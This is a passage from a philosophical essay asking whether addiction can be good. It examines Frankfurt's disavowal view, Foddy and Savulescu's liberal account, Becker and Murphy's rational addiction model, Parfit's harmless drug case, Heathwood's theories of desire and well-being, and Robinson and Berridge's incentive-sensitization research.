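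None of this shows that lost freedom is part of what "addiction" means. People may associate the two without building one into the definition of the other, as they do with summer and holidays. Vonasch and colleagues asked how free Mary was, not whether she was addicted. Researchers could test whether speakers build harm or lost freedom into the word by describing a woman who takes a drug every day and craves it, but comes to no harm and could stop if she chose, and asking people whether she is an addict. If nearly everybody said no, that would support the definition reading, on which badness is part of the word's meaning. That reading is a claim about language, so how people talk is evidence for it.

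### What the findings mean for the disavowal view

How people talk is much weaker evidence about whether a craving is bad, but the experiments can explain why the disavowal view seems right even though it may be wrong. Suppose someone argues that Sandra's heroin craving is bad because she rejects it, and points to our strong sense that the craving isn't part of who she really is. If Knobe is right, we have that sense largely because we already think heroin is bad, so the argument relies on the judgment it was supposed to explain.

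Knobe guesses that we make this mistake because the urges people act on but reject on reflection are very often for something bad, like another drink or a cigarette. We notice this pattern and conclude that the rejection is what matters. Good desires that people reject, like the reverse Sandra's, are rare enough that we seldom have to think about them.

This doesn't show that the disavowal view is false. A view can be true even if people believe it for poor reasons, and most people could be wrong about Sandra. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre discusses Pierpont, a real man whose Christian convictions told him to resist his homosexual urges, and asks which account of his true self is correct. We can't settle this by counting answers, since liberals and conservatives answer differently, in line with their values. Nor can we settle that way whether people are good deep down, as is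 popularly believed, even though Lee and Feldman's participants rated the average person's true self 72 out of 100 for goodness and 27 for badness.

A defender of Frankfurt can also reply that these experiments address a different question. Participants judged what belongs to the deepest, most essential part of a person, whereas Frankfurt asked whether a person has the will he wants. He did call the desire that the unwilling addict sides with more truly the addict's own, but he also allowed people to take sides without serious thought. His theory therefore never implied that the side a person takes will look better or deeper to an observer. Earp and colleagues concede that their results tell us more about how others see an addict than about how addicts see themselves, so Sandra may feel that her craving is alien to her even if strangers disagree.

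This seems to me a good reply on Frankfurt's behalf, and it gives a sensible account of the Sandra who is averse to heroin.

On his account, if she wants to be moved by the desire to use heroin but her aversion keeps stopping her, she lacks the will she wants. She can still be lucky, and an observer can still admire the aversion that protects her.

But the reply defends Frankfurt in a way that weakens the disavowal view. If the averse Sandra is lucky to have her aversion, then she, like Larry, rejects a desire that is good for her. The Sandra who craves heroin rejects her desire in the same way, so if her craving is bad for her, it must be because of what heroin does to her, how the craving feels, or how little control she has over it.

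## The view that addiction is only strong appetite, and can be good

Cravings can also make life more enjoyable. One blogger imagines a genie offering to take away your cravings for food, drink, sleep, warmth and sex, and says they would refuse, because getting things you need and crave is more fun, on the whole, than getting things you merely like. But many people already have about as much food and sleep as they want, so those cravings can't give them much more pleasure. An obvious way for them to enjoy life more would be to acquire new cravings.

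The blogger tried this by setting out to become addicted to coffee, a fairly safe drug. The resulting addiction was mild, and the blogger could still go without coffee for long periods. But the blogger felt relieved and invigorated after drinking it, and thought this was better than drinking it casually or not at all. Other people usually responded with pity.

Most of us would probably refuse the genie too, just as Watson thought that hardly anyone would be glad to live on tasteless capsules. But that doesn't mean we should want more cravings. Hunger is a good craving to have partly because kitchens, shops and mealtimes let most of us satisfy it several times a day. A new craving would need its own supply. Coffee is cheap and easy to find, but someone who craved white truffles just as strongly would spend most of the year longing for them.

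Some of the pleasure may also be mere relief. A man who wore tight shoes all day because it felt good to take them off would be better off with bigger shoes. Coffee is a little like this when the morning cup mainly relieves a headache caused by yesterday's coffee. The comparison with cravings is imperfect, though, since people can enjoy being hungry while dinner is cooking, but nobody enjoys tight shoes.

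The blogger knew the objection that addictions trap people in an obsession that never satisfies them, and accepted that people do not always enjoy what they want. But why should that be truer of strong desires than of mild ones? Part of the answer may be how we use the word "addiction". If a woman gardens every day and obviously loves it, we don't need to call her an addict, because her enjoyment explains what she does. If she hated it, we would look for another explanation. So the habits that people call addictions probably include more than their share of joyless ones, even if strong desires in general are as enjoyable to satisfy as weak ones. Many drugs also please people less the more they take, but a strong desire for something that stays enjoyable would not have that problem.

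### Foddy and Savulescu's liberal account

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu think that strong appetite is all there is to addiction. Their liberal account makes three claims, which Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, quote before criticizing them:

1. Nobody knows whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his addictive desires.
2. Nobody knows whether an addict acts autonomously when he takes drugs.
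3. Addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites.

The first two claims are only about what we don't know. Foddy and Savulescu say that we have no good reason to assume that an addict doesn't put drugs first or isn't in charge of his life, and that we should give addicts the same benefit of the doubt we give everyone else. In an earlier paper (2006), they concluded that a sober heroin addict is competent and able to consent.

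Foddy and Savulescu reach these claims by arguing against two rival positions. Nordenfelt calls these positions the Disease View and the Willpower View in *On Concepts and Theories of Addiction*. On the Disease View, a physiological change in the brain directly causes the addict to seek drugs. Foddy and Savulescu reply that addicts often plan carefully to get their drug, and that any pleasant experience, such as drinking coffee, having sex or exercising, releases dopamine and activates the same reward pathways.

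On the Willpower View, addicts lack self-control. Foddy and Savulescu distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Procedural autonomy is the ability to take in information and choose in line with one's own preferences, while substantive autonomy also requires the preferences to be reasonable. They think we should require only procedural autonomy, because many ordinary choices would not be substantively autonomous. Many addicts endorse their desire, and many don't regret taking the drug, so neither a lack of endorsement nor regret can show that addicts in general lack self-control.

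Like Frankfurt's willing addict, these cases count against a definition of addiction, but plenty of other addicts may still have lost control.

The argument about the brain is weaker. Foddy and Savulescu reason that if the brain changes caused by addiction made it a brain disease, then eating sugar regularly would be a brain disease too. But two effects can work in the same way and differ greatly in size. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, Savulescu (2010) acknowledges that heroin may activate the reward system more powerfully than sugar, but calls this a difference of degree, not of kind. Differences of degree can still matter, as they do between a warm bath and a dangerously hot one. In a comment on the same post, Sinnott-Armstrong objected to Savulescu's comparison of addicts with people who have violent tempers or drive recklessly. Addicts who abstain sometimes suffer severe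 pain, shakes and even delusions, but reckless drivers who slow down for a month do not.

Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, also think that addicts face the same kind of problem with self-control as other people, but that the problem may be much harder for addicts. So one can accept that addictive desires are ordinary in kind and still worry a great deal about them.

Savulescu accepts that addiction may ruin lives and that drug addicts undoubtedly harm themselves, but he objects that we treat drugs differently from other pleasures. Nobody calls for a war on food because some people are addicted to it, and he thinks the pleasure of drugs could have a place in a good life. Foddy and Savulescu similarly conclude in *Addiction is not an affliction* that the problem of addiction is one of managing pleasure.

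Even if addiction is only a strong appetite, we need a further premise to conclude that it can be good. One such premise is that it is good for people to satisfy their appetites for pleasure when nothing else is at stake. If that is true, a man with a strong craving for a cheap, safe and enjoyable drug is like a man with a big appetite who can afford to eat well.

It is less clear what makes an appetite an addiction on this account, since hunger is strong and regular too. In the University at Buffalo discussion, Kelly read Foddy and Savulescu as saying that addiction is roughly a more severe form of acting against one's better judgment, in which people have the appetite more often and give in to it more often. That would explain why addictions are typically more harmful than other lapses. But it fits badly with their appeal to addicts who endorse their desires, because those addicts aren't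 acting against their better judgment. They would do better to say, as Watson does, that an addiction is a strong appetite that someone has acquired.

### Trying to quit and failing

Jeanette Kennett, Steve Matthews and Anke Snoek agree with the liberal account that a person can autonomously choose a life devoted to pleasure, that some people called addicts do so, and that stigma and harsh laws cause many of the harms drug users suffer. But they deny that a desire for pleasure explains what the most severely addicted people do.

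They based this on interviews with 69 people who were dependent on opioids or alcohol. Some said pleasure had been their main reason for using all along, but even they often doubted that drugs served a life of pleasure for long. One young woman had a job she liked and often went to festivals, but because of her drinking she couldn't remember much of what she had enjoyed. Others had enjoyed the drug only at first. One man said his drinking had been good when he was younger, but "I'm just drinking for drinking sake now." Still others had never enjoyed it. One could hardly remember starting and mostly remembered trying to stop.

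One participant called herself a "willing addict" and said that being an addict was all she had ever wanted. But her wish seemed to have more to do with her standing in a family that used and dealt drugs than with pleasure. She had been able to get whatever prescription medicine she wanted since she was a minor, and her family admired her for it. Some endorsements of addiction may be like hers, and these would be little evidence of how good the drug is.

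Kennett and her coauthors compare severe addiction with ordinary weakness of will. A dieter who eats chocolate acts against her better judgment, but her action makes sense because she likes chocolate. Some addicts keep taking a drug that they neither like nor value, and repeatedly fail when they try to stop. Kennett and her coauthors take these failures as evidence that such addicts are not fully autonomous. Because this argument doesn't rely on the claim that wanting drugs is unreasonable, it meets Foddy and Savulescu's demand for a procedural test.

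Like the forum participant who thought people call themselves addicts to excuse their unpopular tastes, Foddy and Savulescu distrust what addicts say about themselves. Kennett and colleagues answer that they interviewed people as philosophers, not as clinicians, and that some participants asked whether they wanted the socially accepted explanation or the true one. Their participants also described pressure in the other direction. One man's boss, who also had a drinking problem, would suggest a lunchtime beer when the man had already had six. This answer is fairly good, because several participants said without embarrassment that they loved using drugs, so they were probably not hiding their pleasure from the interviewers.

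Foddy and Savulescu can still reply. Their second claim was only that we don't know whether addicts are autonomous, and they allow that some are not. The failed attempts to quit show at most that some addictions undermine autonomy, since an addict who has never tried to quit has no failed attempts. This reply is enough if the question is whether addiction is bad by its nature.

They can also point out that failing to keep a resolution does not show which side of the conflict should win. Arpaly's Emily could have resolved every Monday to stay in her chemistry program and kept failing to do the work. Kennett and her coauthors favor a person's reflective side because nobody can be autonomous without the ability to remember the past and plan ahead, which very young children and people with profound amnesia lack. That is true, but the ability to plan may be necessary for autonomy even if some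 plans are wrong. A student who plans to spend every Saturday in the library and always goes dancing instead has not lost the ability to plan.

The reply is weaker for someone who has tried to quit twenty times, in every way he can think of, and who dreads the next drink. Kennett and her coauthors reasonably ask what would count as impaired autonomy on the liberal account if this does not. The 2006 paper's answer is that an outside force makes a choice non-autonomous only if it is irresistible. That standard seems too strict. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger could have refused, as some people do, but he hardly gave up his money freely. So in the worst cases, the claim that we don't know whether addicts are autonomous looks too cautious.

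The interviews cause more trouble for the idea that addiction can be good. Foddy and Savulescu describe addictive desires as appetites for pleasure. Kennett and her coauthors point out that if we insist a drug must be rewarding to anybody who keeps taking it, "rewarding" means no more than "motivating", and no evidence could count against the claim. A better response is that addictions are strong appetites, whether or not they are for pleasure. But the pleasure made it plausible that satisfying them is good. One participant compared the relief of injecting to the relief of no longer bashing your head against a wall, which is like the relief of taking off tight shoes. So an addiction can be good in the way the liberal account suggests only while the person gets pleasure or some other real benefit from it.

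### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy draw an exact distinction between good and bad addictions. They argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan to maximize their utility over time. Their examples include music, jogging, religion, work and television as well as drugs.

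Their model has an addictive good, of which a person consumes an amount c, and another good, y, on which she spends the rest of her money. Utility at any moment depends on y, on c and on S, a stock that sums up the lingering effects of past consumption. The stock changes according to the equation

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. (Their full equation has another term, for spending on ways to make the stock shrink or grow faster, which they drop for most of the analysis.) If δ is 0.5 a year and someone consumes 2 units a year, her stock settles at 4, because at that point it loses 2 units a year and gains 2. She chooses her consumption to maximize her total utility over her lifetime, and she discounts future utility at a rate σ. The larger σ is, the less she cares about the future.

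Becker and Murphy say that a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now makes her consume more of it later. It is not enough for the stock to make the next unit more attractive, since a person who looks ahead also notices what a bigger stock will do to her. Under some simplifying assumptions, she is potentially addicted if and only if

(σ + 2δ) × α<sub>cs</sub> > −α<sub>ss</sub>

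Here α<sub>cs</sub> measures how much a larger stock adds to the value of another unit of consumption. α<sub>ss</sub> is negative and measures how quickly the effect of adding to the stock gets worse as the stock grows. The condition is easier to meet if the person is impatient or the effects of the habit fade quickly.

Becker and Murphy decide separately from this condition whether an addiction is good or bad for her. They call it harmful if a larger stock lowers her utility and earnings, and beneficial if a larger stock raises them.

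### Music and cigarettes

Suppose that a woman's utility from music is

10c − 2c² + cS − S²/4 + 3S

and that her utility from cigarettes is the same except that the last term is −3S. The numbers are invented. The first two terms are what she gets from consuming the thing, after subtracting its price, and they allow for her getting tired of it. The term cS makes each unit more attractive as the habit grows. The last two terms are what the habit does to her whether or not she consumes anything today. It could be a trained ear in one case and damaged lungs in the other.

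Let δ be 0.5 and σ be 0.1. For both goods, α<sub>cs</sub> is 1 and α<sub>ss</sub> is −0.5, so the left side of the condition is (0.1 + 1) × 1 = 1.1 and the right side is 0.5. She is potentially addicted to both, and equally so. If she consumes 2 units a year until her stock settles at 4, her utility works out as follows:

| | Music | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| She has never consumed any | 0 | 0 |
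| She consumes 2 units, with no habit yet | 12 | 12 |
| She consumes 2 units, with a settled habit | 28 | 4 |
| She has a settled habit but has just stopped | 8 | −16 |

The two habits give her equally strong cravings. Each raises the value of a little more consumption from 2 to 6, and stopping either would leave her 20 worse off. But the music habit makes her much better off than when she began, while the smoking habit makes the same cigarettes worth less to her than before. If a craving were bad because it is strong or because it hurts to go without, the two habits would be equally bad.

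The example also explains why someone might want to be rid of a habit without being in conflict about it. A pill that wiped out the stock would raise the smoker's utility from 4 to 12, so she would take it and then light another cigarette. It would lower the music lover's utility from 28 to 12, so she would refuse it. The unhappy smoker and the contented coffee drinker would make the same choices about their pill. In this model, wishing a habit away is just a sensible judgment about its effects.

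Looking ahead changes how much she consumes. If she plans for a very long life, she ends up with 2.5 units of cigarettes a year and 7.5 of music. A little more smoking would then add 5 per unit to her utility now and take away 5 per unit later. She listens to music past the point where she enjoys it, losing 5 per unit now, because a better ear will make up for the loss later.

"Harmful" has a narrow meaning here, since the smoker gets 4 from her settled habit and would get 0 if she had never smoked. A person who foresees everything and can abstain without penalty will not start smoking unless the whole plan looks worthwhile to her at the time. This follows from the assumption that she is rational, not from a finding about smokers. It also doesn't guarantee that the plan will look good later, since someone who cares very little about the future can rationally ruin it. Becker and Murphy themselves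 ask whether we should call such a person rational.

López (2016), in *Beneficial and Harmful Addictions*, describes the same distinction in terms of future costs and benefits to the individual. A jogger who feels better every year but never sees his children would therefore have a beneficial addiction, even if his children objected.

### How well the theory fits addicts

One criticism of theories like this is that they imply addicts are happy, while real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, such as a divorce or the death of someone they love, and would be unhappier still without the drug. In their model, a strong addiction can also have a tipping point. A person whose stock of past consumption is below it drifts back to abstinence, while a person above it goes on to consume a lot. A period of stress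 can push someone past the tipping point, and the addiction may then outlast the stress. They give the example of a soldier who starts using heroin in Vietnam and remains hooked afterward, although they note that most veterans who were addicted to drugs gave them up after returning home.

The theory has more trouble explaining people who are in conflict with themselves. In some rival models, different personalities compete for control of a person, and one of them joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other. Becker and Murphy reject this picture, since their addict has one plan and follows it. She may stop suddenly, and the theory implies that strong addictions end only that way, but she doesn't resolve to stop and then fail. Many of the people Kennett and her coauthors interviewed had repeatedly resolved to stop and failed.

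The theory also uses "addiction" very broadly. A man who enjoys birdwatching more as he learns more about birds may count as addicted, even if he never craves it and doesn't mind missing a weekend. Beneficial addictions in this sense are unsurprising, and they don't show that any craving is good. The example of music and cigarettes is more useful because it hurts to go without. A runner who is restless and irritable on her rest days is a plausible real case, at least if running makes her healthier and happier.

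Becker and Murphy argue that smokers look ahead, citing an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell 34 percent in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although young people are thought to care little about illnesses decades away. These declines are good evidence that many people respond to distant harms, but weaker evidence about addicts, since some of the fall must come from people who never started. Becker and Murphy also admit that those who kept smoking may have been more shortsighted.

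### Is milk addictive?

Unlike theories of blind habit, the theory predicts that an addict who expects cigarettes to become more expensive next year will smoke less now, because a smaller habit will be cheaper to keep up. Economists usually tested this with an equation that relates this year's consumption to last year's, next year's and the price. They took a positive link with last year's consumption as a sign of habit, and a positive link with next year's as a sign that people were looking ahead.

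Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared addictive. Dragone and Raggi (2021) report in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* that milk even looked more addictive than cigarettes in the Canadian data.

Milk passes the test without being addictive. Family size, diet and shopping habits change slowly, so a country drinks about as much milk in one year as in the years before and after, and the test can't distinguish this similarity from addiction. When Auld and Grootendorst ran the test on simulated data, they found that it was likely to give false results when consumption changed slowly, or when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand. An earlier finding that cigarettes pass the test is therefore poor evidence that smokers are rational addicts, though the test's flaws don't show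 that the theory is false.

Dragone and Raggi reanalysed the same Canadian data with an equation that leaves out next year's consumption, and tested whether next year's price affects what people buy now. It did for cigarettes, with a coefficient of −0.140 and a standard error of 0.015, so people smoked less when a price rise was coming. For milk the coefficient was 0.285 with a standard error of 0.169, which is not reliably different from zero. Eggs and oranges also failed the test. Consumption depended on the previous year's consumption to a similar extent for cigarettes (0.879) and milk (0.772), which helps explain why the older test did not distinguish them.

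The new test is an improvement, but it detects foresight rather than craving. A heavy drinker who never thinks about next year's prices would fail it, just as milk drinkers do. Neither test shows whether a habit is good for the people who have it, because the condition for addiction is the same for beneficial and harmful goods.

### Love and attachment

The philosopher Monique Wonderly compares addiction with love, which most people think is good. Addicts often describe the same constant thoughts and longing as people newly in love. Some psychologists and philosophers conclude that love can be an addiction, but Wonderly, in *Attachment, Addiction, and Vices of Valuing*, argues for the converse, that some addictions are attachments.

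On her account, being attached to something means having a lasting desire to engage with it that nothing else would satisfy. Engaging with it also makes the person feel secure, meaning confident in her well-being and her ability to cope, and being apart from it for long makes her feel less secure. Infants are attached to their parents in this way, and adults to their partners. A person can also be attached to running, but not if she could just as happily take up cycling.

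One objection is that a heroin addict doesn't care which batch of heroin he gets, whereas a husband would not accept a substitute for his wife. Another is that drugs may make people feel secure only by removing pain or producing a brief high. Wonderly accepts that many addictions are like this. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a headache isn't attached to it and would happily take another painkiller. But some addicts want one drug in particular, and still want it when it no longer has its physical effects and stronger drugs are available. Smokers who quit often say they feel bereaved. Brian, a methamphetamine user, said that his relationship with the drug had grown to fill the gap as his marriage collapsed, and compared quitting to turning his back on a friend or lover.

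If Wonderly is right, two common explanations of why addiction is bad are insufficient, because they apply to love too. Both addiction and love make people vulnerable to suffering and weaken their self-control. We doubt that a man ever loved his wife if he could stop at will, just as we doubt that a smoker was addicted if he could quit easily. Frankfurt even thought that love is desirable partly because we cannot control whom we love.

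This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that suffering or lost control makes an addiction bad on balance. It is weaker against someone who thinks only that suffering and lost control are bad in one respect. Heartbreak hurts, and a person can accept that the pain is bad while thinking that love is worth it. Love also gives us reasons to accept the pain it causes, and a drug doesn't give us those reasons. A woman who grieves for her husband has lost someone who mattered in his own right and who may have loved her back. Brian's grief for methamphetamine may have felt much the same, but he hadn't lost anything of that kind.

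Wonderly therefore looks for the fault in how people value the thing they are addicted to. She considers Summers's idea that addicts value something more than they should, but doubts that this is true of every addiction. It seems most plausible for substances that do serious damage and offer only brief, shallow benefits. It is much less plausible for running or music, which can deserve a good deal of devotion even if a person is miserable for a week when an injury or a broken piano keeps her from them.

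## Whether satisfying a craving benefits the person

Some of the people whom Kennett and her coauthors interviewed kept taking a drug that they neither liked nor valued. In one sense they got what they wanted every time, because they set out to get the drug and got it. If getting what you want is good in itself, this did them some good, even if the harm was much greater. People could then improve their lives by acquiring new wants and satisfying them.

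### Getting what one wants

According to the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014), describes it as one of the leading theories and defends it against many objections. On this theory, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants happens, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. One argument for the theory is that it is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her.

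Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, breaks the simplest version of the theory into three claims:

1. Every satisfied desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad in itself for that person.
2. The stronger the desire, the better it is to satisfy it and the worse it is to frustrate it.
3. The value of a life for the person living it is the sum of all these goods and bads.

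Satisfying a desire benefits a person only if she wants the thing for its own sake. If I want to turn on the stereo only to hear a song, turning it on does me no good unless I hear the song. The person must also still want the thing while she is getting it.

The theory doesn't imply that heroin addicts are well off. Heathwood imagines a thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river and falls ill. On the theory, drinking is good in itself for him because he badly wanted to drink, but the illness frustrates so many of his other desires that he would have been better off staying thirsty. Heroin might likewise satisfy a strong desire tonight and frustrate dozens of others over the next ten years. A defender of the theory can explain much of what is bad about real addictions this way.

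### Parfit's harmless drug

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, describes an addiction without any such harms. Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you plenty of the drug, so you can always satisfy it at once. The injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

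Parfit supposes that you would rather not become addicted and would always regret it. But your reasons for minding are not strong. You might dislike the idea of being addicted to anything, and it would be a nuisance to always carry the drug with you. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10, your wish not to be addicted has a strength of 2, and we count each once a day. Then the addiction gives you 10 − 2 = 8 units of well-being a day, or 2,920 a year. So according to the simple theory, Parfit does you a great favor by injecting you, which is hard to believe.

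The sum depends partly on whether we count how long a person goes on wanting a thing while he has it, as Heathwood's version of the theory does. If the injection takes five minutes and you wish all day that you weren't addicted, that frustrated wish might outweigh your satisfied desire for the drug. But this doesn't save the theory, because we can imagine a slower injection or a stronger desire.

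One could also revise the theory to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have, borrowing the central idea of the disavowal view. Parfit rejects this revision because of what it implies about pain. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have this desire, since the state wouldn't be painful if he didn't mind it. On the revised theory his desire would not count, so being in great pain couldn't be bad for him.

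Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Your desire for this morning's injection is local. You would globally prefer not to be addicted, so the addiction is bad for you. Parfit says we can leave out your morning desires because you have already considered them in forming your global preference.

Parfit's solution gives the result he wants, but it makes the badness of an addiction depend on the addict's attitude to it. If the contented coffee drinker prefers a life with her craving to a life without it, then her craving is good for her. The solution also lets a weak preference about one's life override any number of strong desires. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, compares the addict to someone with a severe religious upbringing who regularly enjoys innocent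 pleasures and would prefer not to. It would be best for this person to lose the preference, but if that is impossible, Heathwood thinks the next best thing is to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the unsatisfied preference.

Heathwood also doubts that Parfit can separate global preferences from local ones. This morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so a preference about it could count as global. Some people never form preferences about their lives as a whole, but take things one day at a time. If only global preferences count, it is unclear how anything could be good or bad for them.

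### Two senses of "want"

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a different solution. He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines that he has been working indoors all morning and longs to go for a walk. Just as he gets up, he receives a note from a deeply depressed acquaintance asking him to come round. Gosling goes, with a sinking heart. He chose the visit when he could have gone for a walk, so he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. But it would also be natural for him to say that he didn't want to visit at all.

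Heathwood concludes that "want" has two senses. In the behavioral sense, a person wants whatever he is disposed to try to get, and the strength of the desire depends on what he would choose. In the genuine-attraction sense, a person wants something if it appeals to him and he is at least a little enthusiastic about it, and the more it appeals to him, the stronger the desire. Gosling wanted to make the visit only in the behavioral sense. On Heathwood's theory, a person benefits only from satisfying genuine-attraction desires.

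The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. On Heathwood's theory, turning on radios does this man no good, because it holds no appeal for him. Heathwood suspects that Parfit's addict is similar, in which case the morning injection does him no good either. If the drug does appeal to the addict, and still appeals to him while he takes it, it benefits him even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood accepts this, and thinks that giving someone a harmless addiction of this sort would be like introducing a friend to a new food or hobby. He thinks we resist this conclusion partly because the word "addiction" leads us to expect harm.

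Heathwood later argued that Parfit's case may be impossible. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. But his addict strongly wants the injection even while knowingly receiving it, so by Parfit's own account the injection is pleasant. If so, the addict simply has a harmless pleasure that he wishes he didn't want, much like the dieter's ice cream.

### What this means for the unwilling addict

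Heathwood also rejects the proposal to count only desires that a person wants to have. It implies that people who live in the moment and never think about their own desires all have worthless lives, as do animals and people whose mental disabilities prevent such thoughts. By the same reasoning, it would be odd if Frankfurt's wanton didn't benefit from a good dinner because he had no view about his appetite.

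Here is how each theory would treat Parfit's addict, using the same invented numbers and supposing that he really hates being addicted, so that his wish is not just a behavioral desire:

| Desires that count | The morning's desire | The wish not to be addicted | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | +10 | −2 | +8 |
| Only those he doesn't mind having | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Only global preferences | 0 | −2 | −2 |
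| Only genuine attractions, if the drug doesn't appeal to him | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Only genuine attractions, if the drug appeals to him | +10 | −2 | +8 |

On Heathwood's theory, an addict's wish to be free of his addiction is one more unsatisfied desire, and it counts in proportion to its strength. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything to overcome his addiction, so his wish might have a strength of 12 instead of 2. He would then be worse off with his addiction, even if the drug appealed to him, because he isn't getting something he wants very much. The wish doesn't cancel the value of satisfying his craving, and he would be no better off if someone took away the drug's appeal and left him addicted.

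Frankfurt's "will" is the desire that moves a person to act, so it corresponds to the behavioral sense of "want". So although the unwilling addict always acts on his craving, we can't tell from this whether satisfying it does him any good.

A wish to be rid of a craving can also be merely behavioral. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. He craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month but never gives in, and then the desire goes away. Every day of that month he did what he most wanted to do, in the behavioral sense. He would still say the month was horrible, because smoking appealed to him and not smoking didn't. If he then dies suddenly of something unrelated, quitting has brought him only a bad month. So an addict who is firmly committed to his resolution may be worse off while he keeps it, and may be right to keep it only because of what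 comes later.

### How wanting and liking come apart

All this assumes that a person can be strongly moved to get something he doesn't enjoy. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think this happens in addiction, and they review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024).

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and his colleagues tested this on rats, which, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced pleasure, drugs that block it should have made rats lick their lips less at sweet tastes, but they made no difference. The researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the parts of the rats' brains that matter most for reward. These rats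 never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, the rats reacted as normal rats do. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without showing any more enjoyment.

Rats can't report pleasure, and their facial reactions are indirect evidence of it, but the findings in people are similar. Lowering people's dopamine reduces how much they say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

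Robinson and Berridge call the motivation that depends on dopamine "wanting", with quotation marks, because a person can have it without being aware of it. According to their theory of addiction, taking a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between, makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive. This change, called sensitization, lasts for months or years after the person stops taking the drug. Because the dopamine system produces "wanting" and not liking, these people come to "want" the drug more and more, whether or not they enjoy it more.

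Cues direct this "wanting" at a particular drug. The brain learns to associate the drug with things that go with it, such as a lighter or a certain street, which then grab the person's attention and set off a burst of "wanting". Vivid thoughts of taking the drug can do the same. Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, but begin to as the plane nears its destination. Stress, excitement and withdrawal can make the burst stronger. Cue-triggered "wanting" would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

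In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons to receive an infusion. One gave them salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so low that it caused no pleasure and no measurable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, though they wouldn't work for a real placebo.

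These people had no craving they could report, so the experiments don't show what it is like to crave something one doesn't enjoy. Medicated Parkinson's patients are a closer example. Some of their drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients on them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Other patients take far more medicine than their doctors prescribe, and some visit several neurologists to get it. These patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do.

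Researchers have even made rats "want" something painful. They stimulated part of the amygdala, a region that can activate the dopamine system, whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave it mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after a shock or two, but these rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. *Wanting what hurts*, published in 2025, found that stimulating a single type of amygdala neuron was enough to produce this attraction, and suggests that it may be a laboratory model of addiction. But no addict has had such stimulation, so the experiments mainly show that wanting can be completely separate from liking.

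### Does liking fade?

Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that "wanting" a drug grow out of proportion to liking it, so an addict may still enjoy the drug. Despite the common claim that addicts no longer enjoy their drug, Robinson and Berridge say there is little evidence that liking usually declines.

The best evidence they cite comes from a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more as time went on, while their liking for it stayed high. According to an editorial on the study, *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* (2021), the people most likely to develop the disorder had felt the greatest stimulation, liking and wanting when the researchers first gave them alcohol. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*, a survey of people's own reports, found that people with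 more severe habits wanted the drug or activity more but liked it slightly less.

Many alcoholics may get real pleasure from drinking. Suppose a man's liking for a drink stays at 4 while his desire for it grows from 4 to 10. On the simple desire theory, each drink is now worth 10 to him. It seems more plausible that each drink is worth the same as before, and that only the trouble of going without has grown.

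### Heroin and other doubts about the theory

Most of the early evidence for Robinson and Berridge's theory came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, and critics have argued that the theory doesn't fit heroin. In brain scans of people addicted to heroin, neither expecting the drug nor taking a dose that gave them a euphoric high had a detectable effect on dopamine in the striatum, where the theory predicts a rise. Users also tend to take heroin at home and cocaine in livelier places, which suggests to some researchers that the two addictions work differently.

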